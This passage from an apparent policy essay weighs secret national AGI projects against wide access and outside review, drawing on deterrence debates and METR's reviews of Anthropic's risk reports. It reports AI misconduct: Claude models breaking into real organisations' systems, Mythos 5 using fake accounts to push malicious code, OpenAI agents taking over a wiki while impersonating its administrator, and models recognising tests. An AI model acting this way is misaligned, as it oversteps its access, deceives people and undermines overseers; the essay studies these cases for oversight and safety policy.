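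Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state's choice affects what its rival does. If America races, China is more likely to conclude that it must race too. If America doesn't, it can still use deterrence or offer cooperation to keep China from racing. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival will race no matter what, because they don't think any real state is in that position.

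Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, present the argument to scholars of international relations. The three risks they identify are being overtaken, triggering a war and losing control of the AI. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore assess the same situation and each believe it would win a war. The paper shares two authors with *Against racing to AGI* and draws on *The Manhattan Trap*, so the three papers' agreement is not independent confirmation.

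Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful about preventive war, however. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not end the rival's programme anyway. But America did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

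They see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". America isn't consistently acting as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed some shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The evidence about China is useful against the claim that it will race regardless, but it covers only what China says and does in public, which would look much the same if China were running a closed project.

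### Could the threat of sabotage hold?

Deterrence requires a state to notice when its rival crosses a line. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that this is harder than the theory assumes. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* (Modern War Institute) questions the common belief that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival reaches superintelligence. A large data centre is easy to find, but it is much harder to tell from outside what its chips are being used for.

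*Refining MAIM* (2025), written by David Abecassis and published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further, arguing that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a finished model can improve considerably once they give it better tools. A foreign spy agency has even less information. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis replies that this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

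Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without their theory. That is true, but it doesn't show that deterrence would work when neither side can see the other clearly. Their better answer is that states will spy on each other's AI projects and prepare attacks anyway, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands exist to do that.

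The line is also hard to draw. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. MIRI objects that this is very late to intervene, and that a laboratory could get there in small steps, none big enough to justify an attack. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of this automation had arguably begun, because developers relied so heavily on AI to write their code. It would be hard to say when that reliance became grounds for an attack.

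Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have said that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without specifying how devastating, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite projections that fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. The comparison with cyberattacks only partly works, because a laboratory could cross an AI red line without realizing it while trying to build a better programming assistant, whereas someone who attacks a power grid knows that they are attacking it.

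Even if a rival sees the line crossed, sabotage may not stop the project. Developers can restart from an earlier copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which America and China kept sabotaging each other's AI projects, and both projects slowed but continued. He admits the sample is small.

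Dispersal would weaken the threat further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, and methods for training a model across many sites, to reduce the need for giant data centres in the long run. Deterrence might therefore delay a project without permanently stopping it. They also warn that if a project became nearly immune to hacking and covert sabotage, its rivals could threaten it only with missiles.

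Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND ask why a state would give in to the threat. Stopping its project would mean losing it, and sabotage alone could do no worse. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the state carries on, because the state has to spend money on defence and has a reason to avoid the riskiest methods. If it fortifies its data centres and refuses to negotiate, other states learn what it intends and can consider "sober next steps", a phrase that presumably includes force.

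MAIM might encourage a state to strike first. Under MAD, a state can safely wait because it can retaliate even after an attack, but under MAIM, waiting may mean losing everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a formal model of the race, likewise finds that an AGI race has no equivalent of the second strike. A government could also misread what was going on inside a data centre and fire on the wrong one.

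Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on acting first, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. But China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Hendrycks and Khoja say the pressure to attack comes from superintelligence itself, and that clear warnings and milder forms of sabotage give frightened states options short of war. They also suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging the leader or stealing its models.

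The critics seriously weaken the case for MAIM as a plan for keeping the peace, but they do much less to defend the closed national project, because a rival could attack it without being sure of success.

### What secrecy does to a rival's fear

Under a "share none" policy, a rival would probably still detect the project from its electricity demand, but would have to guess how far it had progressed and what its leaders meant to do with it.

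The policy would also hide the things that might reassure a rival. Suppose that America gets two years ahead and then spends six months checking its systems, as Aschenbrenner hopes. The data centre would still draw power and the project would still publish nothing. From Beijing, the pause could look the same as the final push, so it would give China no reason to slow down. If the project also kept its safety findings secret, China couldn't judge how likely America was to lose control of its AI. Such a loss of control would endanger China even if America's intentions were peaceful.

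*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to destroy them. Saying so isn't enough, and neither is spending money to prove it, because a government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gladly spend the same amount to keep them quiet until it was ready. Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders change, and they may want different things once nobody can stop them.

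A stronger approach would be to build AI that can't or won't help with such an attack, but its makers don't yet know how to guarantee this. A rival would also need to verify that the systems it knows about have these limits and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. The second check might require America to let outsiders track large numbers of its chips. A "share none" policy would rule out both checks.

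Patell and Guest also suggest less ambitious steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how an AI should behave. They think several weak measures together might be enough, because a rival may doubt that domination is possible, that America is close to it or that America wants it. But if the project kept those documents secret, a foreign government would have only America's word that they included that commitment.

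Given the same uncertainty, supporters of secrecy can reasonably reply that openness reassures a rival only if what it reveals is reassuring. If the project were three months from superintelligence, publishing its results could provoke the attack everyone feared, and concealing them might keep it safe until then. But a rival who expects America to hide a breakthrough has to be suspicious all the time, including in the years when there isn't one.

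Leaving AI to private companies wouldn't remove the suspicion either. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote. A closed national project would make this existing suspicion worse.

Inspections could reduce that fear, but they can also give away secrets. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its word, but not so much that it helps an enemy. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because of this problem. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about monitoring superintelligence, because they expect a project to build it to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Today's frontier laboratories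 don't fit that description, because they sell their models to the public. A closed national project fits it better, so inspectors would know where to go, but the project's own rules would keep them out.

Security that works too well can also undermine deterrence by sabotage. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), this deterrence needs projects secure enough to keep their models away from terrorists and criminals, but open enough for rival states to see their progress and sabotage them. A "share none" project would try to shut out rival states as well. If it succeeded, a frightened rival government could no longer spy on the project or sabotage it covertly, and would have to choose between trusting it and bombing it.

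## The case for many developers and wide access

Most critics of an AGI race, including Katzke and Futerman, want governments to hold back, but another group of critics wants the technology to spread. They argue that nobody can dominate a world in which many people and companies have powerful AI. They also think a country becomes strong by using AI throughout its economy, which it can't do if a military project keeps the best models to itself.

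Many developers and wide access are separate goals. Several companies could each build AGI and keep their methods secret, and a single company could sell access to everyone.

### Making computers defensible

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann distrust centralised solutions in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017). They argue that even if the makers of the first AGI locked it inside a computer it couldn't escape, knowledge of how to build one would still spread, and eventually someone would build another and release it. A closed project could only delay this. The only limits on the released system would be those that other computers could enforce, and an AGI would be good at finding flaws in those computers. They conclude that the world's computers have to be secure however well the first project guards its work.

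Peterson and colleagues think this kind of security is possible because some protections don't depend on how clever the attacker is. Even a superintelligence can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. Their best example is seL4, a small operating-system core that controls what other programs can do. It has a mathematical proof of its security, and it survived a simulated attack that no other software had withstood.

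The proof assumes that the chip works as designed, but a manufacturer could have built in a trap door. An AGI might also persuade its operators to release it. Peterson and colleagues doubt that people are that gullible, but Harris and Harris considered the danger serious enough to recommend that nobody use a highly persuasive model alone.

A second protection is least privilege, which Peterson and colleagues call least authority. On many computers, a program can do almost anything its user can, so a game could read the user's email. Under least authority, the game would have access only to the screen and its own saved files, and so would an attacker who took it over. Compartmentalisation applies the same idea to staff. For AI systems, Peterson and colleagues would combine least authority with other measures, such as inspecting a system's internals, rewarding cooperation and monitoring what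 the system does, so that each measure covers gaps in the others.

Peterson and colleagues also propose a network of automated monitors that watch one another. They designed it for a different danger, weapons made with advanced nanotechnology, which satellites couldn't detect. The monitors would look for signs of weapons that everyone had agreed on in advance, and would report to humans only if they found any. If one monitor malfunctioned, the others would act against it. The design would be public, and every country would switch the system on at the same moment. The plan has a weakness similar to one in MAIM, because whichever side was ready first might attack instead of waiting. Peterson and colleagues admit this and have no simple answer.

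For AGI itself, they want many systems with different owners and goals that keep one another in check, much as the US Constitution divides power between branches of government. If engineers knew how to make one AGI serve humanity, they could use the same knowledge to build many that respected limits. Peterson and colleagues accept the slowness and inefficiency of checks and balances because they care more about avoiding tyranny than about finding the ideal ruler.

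Peterson and colleagues find it encouraging that society already restrains corporations and states, which are far more capable than any one person. But corporations and states are made of people, who can resign, strike or leak, and who think at human speed. AGI systems might have none of these weaknesses. Peterson and colleagues also expect human skills to lose most of their economic value, so they suggest giving everyone a share of the unclaimed resources in space to trade with. Spreading AGI among many owners would not by itself ensure that everyone else had enough to live on.

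The idea still has supporters. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel calls open, decentralised development the safest route. He also reports early signs of AI systems improving themselves.

### Strength through adoption

The economic argument treats AI as more like electricity than a bomb. Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and is most valuable when people redesign other things around it. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarises a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding on how such technologies affect competition between great powers. According to that summary, countries rise more by adopting these technologies across many sectors than by dominating a few leading industries. Ding said in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025) that the leaders of past industrial revolutions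 were not necessarily the countries that monopolised the newest inventions.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies this to armed forces. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing until the 1920s. Factory owners gained little when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. They gained much more once each machine had its own motor and they could rearrange the factory. The US Navy was also slow to adopt radio. It could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea.

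Before the First World War, Russia's military tried hard to electrify. It sponsored research, trained scientists, tested equipment and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. It did well in a few areas, such as electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled workers, and it depended on foreign parts that the war cut off. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russians at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where Russian forces had so little communications equipment and expertise that the Germans could read their marching orders.

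Russia's economy was weaker than Britain's overall, which might by itself explain its trouble with electricity. To check this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia came far closer to matching Britain in submarines, which suggests that its shortage of electrical industry did particular damage.

A closed AGI project could put the United States in Russia's position, with brilliant researchers and a few impressive applications but not enough engineers outside the project who had spent years using the technology. Ding and Dafoe think a broad base of AI engineers matters more to a military than access to star researchers.

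They acknowledge that a single historical case can't settle the matter, and their timetable looks slow for AI. If AI followed electricity's path, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, yet Claude Mythos Preview was already breaking into test networks in 2026. If AGI, unlike electricity, can do the work of the engineers, managers and trainers who normally spread a new technology, a closed project might not need a broad industry behind it. Ding's argument is therefore stronger the more AGI still needs people and institutions to adapt around it, and it is weakest if Aschenbrenner is right about automated researchers.

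The argument also implies that theft is less dangerous, because a rival that copies a model still has to put it to use. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that China is much weaker at this than at invention, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies and its regulatory obstacles. He calls such a gap a "diffusion deficit", and ChinaTalk quotes him arguing that a rising power with one is less likely to sustain its rise. A "share none" policy would deliberately create such a deficit in America.

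A closed American project would also leave foreign customers to other suppliers, since it could offer them no alternative. A speaker at Harvard Kennedy School asked what would happen to American influence if the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Huawei built a joint system of models, chips and applications and exported it to poorer countries.

### Keeping only the last step secret

A government can protect military technology without taking over the industry behind it. A stealth bomber needs electricity, steel, computers and jet engines, all of which have large civilian industries. The armed forces buy these and keep secret the designs, the specialised parts and how everything is combined. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their supply chain.

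The same could work for AI if a general model becomes a military capability only after someone adds classified data, special tools and knowledge of the mission. Soldiers could then use much the same model as civilians, and a spy who stole the model would not learn how the army used it. The Pentagon already relies on commercial models in a similar way.

Hacking is a difficult case for this argument. Mythos could find and exploit flaws without any special military additions, so there was little left to add in secret. An AGI that could plan a campaign, write the software and design the weapons would need even fewer additions. Keeping the additions secret protects less as the model itself gets closer to being a finished weapon.

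### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer makes the free-market case in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 R Street Institute essay. He argues directly against proposals for the government to own part of the AI companies or share their profits, but he also opposes central control in general.

His first objection is that officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. In a market, rival firms try different ideas and customers abandon the bad ones. Some of today's leading AI firms were unknown to the public a few years ago, and a government that had merged the industry before they appeared might have shut them out.

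Thierer also expects companies to put more effort into pleasing politicians. In the 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American air fares and routes, and concluded that it protected airlines from competition so thoroughly that it should be abolished. Thierer's newer example is the Trump administration, which used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

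Thierer's third concern is that America would lose its lead over other countries by copying the central control that many authoritarian governments favour. His fourth is censorship, because officials who controlled an AI company could influence the answers the public gets from its models. He would rather deal with AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

The competition argument applies directly to a merged AGI project, which would have no domestic rival to expose a mistaken technical choice. The censorship argument applies less directly, since a fully closed project would give the public no model to censor. People would have to rely on whatever weaker systems the government still allowed. Thierer doesn't discuss theft or misuse, the main reasons people give for state control. Competition can produce excellent models, but it doesn't prevent a company from selling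 one to someone who uses it to attack a hospital.

### What Bostrom concedes and denies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a more mixed view of openness. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is mostly about developers who publish their code and scientific ideas, which goes further than selling access to a finished model.

Bostrom accepts much of the case for sharing. In the near term, openness spreads useful tools cheaply. In the long term, it makes a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, which was one of the reasons Elon Musk gave for founding OpenAI. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it doesn't reveal too much else. Outside critics are especially useful on safety, because developers get less objective feedback about it than about performance and so can fool themselves more easily. He also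 favours openness about a project's goals, since rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to rush.

He worries most about the end of the race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them finish at about the same time. The leader then can't pause to install and test a way of controlling its system, which is also why Aschenbrenner wants a long lead. It can't accept a safety measure that makes its AI much slower, either.

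Bostrom also doubts Peterson and colleagues' hope that many AIs would keep one another in check. Competition among humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet. Systems that share published code might also share a flaw and fail together, although he admits that a single developer's systems could be even more alike.

A developer could publish its work while AGI is still distant and stop as it gets close. Bostrom sees the appeal, but a policy the developer can reverse gives outsiders little assurance that they will share in the benefits.

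These objections weaken the case for open science more than the case for wide access. A company can sell access to its model while keeping its weights and methods secret, though competitors can still learn from the model's answers. Several such companies would still be racing one another.

### Attackers and defenders

Wide access also helps attackers, and every new user adds to the risk of misuse. Its advocates reply that it increases the number of people who can prevent attacks as well.

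The reply is most convincing for software. A company can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it. A closed military project might find the same flaws and have good reason to keep them secret. Peterson and colleagues point out that governments already collect undisclosed flaws to use in future attacks. If a "share none" project did this, hospitals and banks would remain exposed to any rival that later found the same flaws.

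But defenders have to do more than find flaws. Peterson and colleagues predicted in 2017 that, before AGI arrived, attack software would learn to discover new flaws in its target during an attack, and that existing systems would not survive it. Mythos's success against the AI Security Institute's test networks suggests that part of that prediction was right. The same skill helps the defenders in Project Glasswing, but after a model reports a flaw, someone still has to confirm it, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and persuade users to install it, all of which an attacker can skip.

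Security flaws can take a long time to fix. Even OpenAI, with plenty of money and every reason to hurry, reportedly left serious ones unfixed for months. Peterson and colleagues note that engineers have known most of the techniques for building secure computers since the 1960s and 1970s. Few companies adopted them, because that would mean rebuilding software worth trillions of dollars, and even a 3% extra cost usually stops a security measure from spreading. Peterson and colleagues hope the software will be replaced gradually, as cities make buildings safer against earthquakes whenever owners renovate. If AI speeds up finding flaws more than fixing them, releasing a model to everyone at once helps attackers first, even if defenders benefit more in the end.

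This favours giving defenders a head start, as Glasswing does, but not keeping the model from them indefinitely. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. If so, defenders will need the extra time whatever Washington does. The June order against Anthropic also showed how uncertain a restriction can be once a model is on sale, since officials issued it over a possible way around the model's safeguards against hacking.

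Biology is much harder to defend, because people can't download a repair for their immune systems. Bostrom imagines an organism that is cheap to engineer and extremely expensive to protect against. If many independent groups could make it, someone would probably release it eventually, by accident or on purpose. Even Peterson and colleagues think that preventing biological attacks would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state, which is why they want automated monitors that keep most of what they see private. Until such monitors exist, a developer could sell access to a model but block its help with dangerous biology. That block is easier to enforce when the developer keeps the weights, because anyone who can download them can try to train the restriction away.

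## The case for tight security with outside scrutiny

A developer can keep its model's weights secure and still let outsiders question the model, see its test results and read the argument that it is safe. Some critics of a closed project want this combination. They agree with Aschenbrenner that the weights must not be stolen, but they don't trust a small group of insiders to judge whether an AGI is under control.

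### A few dozen judges

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) makes the argument most fully. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superintelligence. He expects the first AGI to stay secret for some months by default. In 2025 he guessed that companies already had new abilities working internally three to nine months before announcing them. The leaders of an AGI project would want a longer gap, because publicity could bring a backlash, faster competitors or a shutdown. They would also need fewer people than earlier secret projects, since the AGI could do much of the research.

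Kokotajlo imagines a company working with a few people from the executive branch, but a military project would probably restrict access at least as tightly. A few dozen people would have to find out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to act on.

One of his examples is a proposal to retrain a system so that researchers could follow its high-level thoughts. The retraining would take time and money and weaken the system, and it might not work. People in a hurry could easily decide that the system was probably fine already. Outside experts might disagree, but each one they consulted could leak information, so they would consult few.

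The Manhattan Project faced this kind of decision when some of its physicists worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued for a while and concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo expects an AGI project to have arguments with similar stakes, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

He separates failures that a system tries to hide from failures that it doesn't. Developers can find and fix the ones it doesn't hide as they go. But if a system is more capable than its makers and has access to everything they own, a single failure that it tries to hide could be catastrophic. He compares AI development with SpaceX, whose engineers use well-understood physics to simulate each Starship launch. Starships have still blown up, and the engineers have fixed the faults and tried again. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what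 goals a training run will produce, and no reliable way to measure those goals afterwards.

His best guess is that a secret project would end with a misaligned system that the people in charge believed was aligned, though he says he isn't confident of this. He also fears what the small group in charge might do with a system that did obey them.

### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify the race and help whoever cut the most corners. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever America announces. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what is going on even if the American public doesn't, much as Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

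He had also treated openness as a choice between near-total secrecy and publishing the weights and code. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the systems can do, scientists can study them, and terrorists still can't get the weights.

The claim about rivals is the weakest part of this argument. Rendall and colleagues saw no clear sign that China was racing to superintelligence, and if they are right, a public record of American milestones might persuade it to start. Secrecy would prevent that only if China's spies failed to discover the milestones. Otherwise, it would hide them only from people who might have helped with safety.

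### What Kokotajlo would publish

Kokotajlo wants chief executives to say publicly that secretly training AGI would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. Voluntary commitments and government rules would make the promise hard to break in secret. Once a company's internal models passed certain scores, it would publish a leaderboard of its best internal results on every important ability.

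The company would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to every model it was still using internally. The researchers would send questions to the models over a closely monitored connection and could not copy them. Finally, it would publish and keep updating a safety case, a reasoned argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe. The public could comment on the safety case, and employees could criticise it online without asking their managers first.

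Kokotajlo estimates that all this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem. Ten thousand researchers would outnumber a silo of forty by 250 to one, although most of them would know less about the system and work on it part-time. The same small group would still make the decisions. One reader objected under the post that these include the most important one, which goals to build into the system.

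Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner. He thinks project leaders will exaggerate this drawback, because a safety case doesn't help a rival build anything and the main adversaries will have spies anyway. His answer works better for the safety case than for the rest of the package. Among 10,000 researchers, some would surely report to a foreign intelligence service. Monitoring could stop them from sending the millions of questions needed to distil the model, but not from learning what the model can do. And a frightened rival would see from a leaderboard when it was running out of time to attack.

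### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

There is now some evidence on whether outsiders notice what insiders miss. Most of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, and concerns Anthropic, which publishes reports on the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe. The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), put the risk from misaligned models at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR.

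In 2026 the reviews became more critical. METR (2026) reviewed a February report on Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed it again in March after Anthropic revised it. In another February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk through automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published a second review in May that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes.

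Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives a good idea of what a public safety case looks like. Its argument about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm, that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from most of the rest. The report also lists ways this argument could fail, including that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

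*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a 186-page report in which Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company didn't notice for eleven months.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October. It describes itself as "relatively lightweight" because it was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

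Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Limited capabilities in current models are no reassurance about later, more capable ones. Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

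The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much better access for a separate study, published in November. Between mid-August and late October, it had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic, who conducted some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from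 the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also differed on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding it up "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

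In both autumn reviews, METR accepted that the risk was low but found the argument for that conclusion weaker than Anthropic had presented it. Anthropic's overstatement is a mild form of the overconfidence that Kokotajlo predicts. The reviews don't show that outsiders would catch an AI that was hiding its aims, which is the failure he fears most.

### What the incident disclosures taught others

Anthropic also disclosed accidents in its own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to be simulations with no internet connection, and the models were told so, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet.

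Anthropic first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and announced three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident, but they did so because the company had to show its records to METR.

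Other developers could use several of these details. The same outside firm had built all four tests, so its other customers had reason to check their own. Telling a model it was in a simulation had also proved a poor substitute for cutting the connection, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly but hadn't tried to hide their actions.

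Anthropic gave Congress a more reassuring account. According to a list of criticisms in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote in a letter it later walked back that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". If a classified project had sent that letter, few outsiders would have had anything to compare it with.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they more often recognised that they were being tested. If they were recognising the tests, their good behaviour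 is weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere, and a project that ran all its own tests might never hear this less flattering explanation.

OpenAI was slower to share. Its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks together. Some of their edits imitated the administrator's username, with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. According to *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026), OpenAI apparently knew about this many months before it became public. Until then, other companies had no reason to look for similar behavior in their own systems.

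### Sharing safety methods and withholding the rest

If disclosures like these are useful, a government could try to publish what it learns about controlling AI and keep secret what it learns about making AI more capable. Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because if they publish only a verdict, everyone else has to trust their judgement.

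She says AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, since private exchanges with competitors are legally and socially awkward. But those documents are usually too vague for another company to copy the method and see whether it works. Scientists outside the industry need the details too. They would suffer as much as anyone if AI escaped human control, but would gain much less from faster development than the companies' staff, so they might weigh safety against speed differently. Published evidence also lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

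Some evidence is fairly easy to share without revealing how to make AI more capable. For example, a company could describe how it monitors its agents, what the monitor missed and what went wrong as a result. This would help anyone control an AI but would be of little use for building a stronger one. It could also help an attacker avoid the monitor, so the company might have to fix the weakness before publishing.

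Evidence about the speed of research is much harder to separate from information that would help a competitor. To judge how close a company is to an intelligence explosion, outsiders need to know how much its AI contributes to research and how, and competitors would like to know the same things. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A military project that feared China would probably remove even more.

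METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A classified project could adopt both practices without losing much secrecy, but a strict "share none" policy would rule them out.

### Could cleared reviewers do the same job?

Supporters of a closed project can reply that it could also have critics, as long as they had security clearances. METR's record arguably supports them better than it supports Kokotajlo, because its most useful findings came from private documents and a handful of trusted people. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff, far fewer than 10,000 researchers, company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*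 (春夏冬, 2026). A government could clear several hundred scientists, show them everything and give them the power to halt a training run, which METR doesn't have.

A single project would also have no domestic competitor to cite as a reason for hiding evidence from reviewers or rushing ahead despite their warnings. This advantage is real but easy to overstate, because competition doesn't always prevent a company from slowing down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after this year's incidents.

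A lone project would give its reviewers nothing to compare it with, whereas Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the risk from AI agents inside the companies. In the November study, METR estimated from Anthropic's models alone that benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Nobody would have seen this discrepancy if there had been only one developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for it: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

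Evaluators' independence is a problem for both sides. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies' employees, and that any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. Gyges thinks the standards for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

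Cleared reviewers would be in an even weaker position if the government that ran the project could also cancel their clearances. Anthropic can redact METR's risk analysis, but under the October arrangement it can't stop METR from publishing one. A cleared reviewer who thought the project was about to lose control of its AI could warn only other people with clearances, and might go to prison for telling anyone else. Congress could partly make up for this by giving reviewers fixed terms, the power to stop a training run and a right to report to legislators.

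Even then, a few hundred people chosen by the government would probably miss things that a wider group would find. The evidence from Anthropic shows that a few outsiders are much better than none, but nobody has yet tested whether thousands are much better than a few.

### Three designs for a less secretive project

Several writers have tried to design a project that keeps tight security or a single developer without leaving everything to one government's insiders. The table compares three of their designs.

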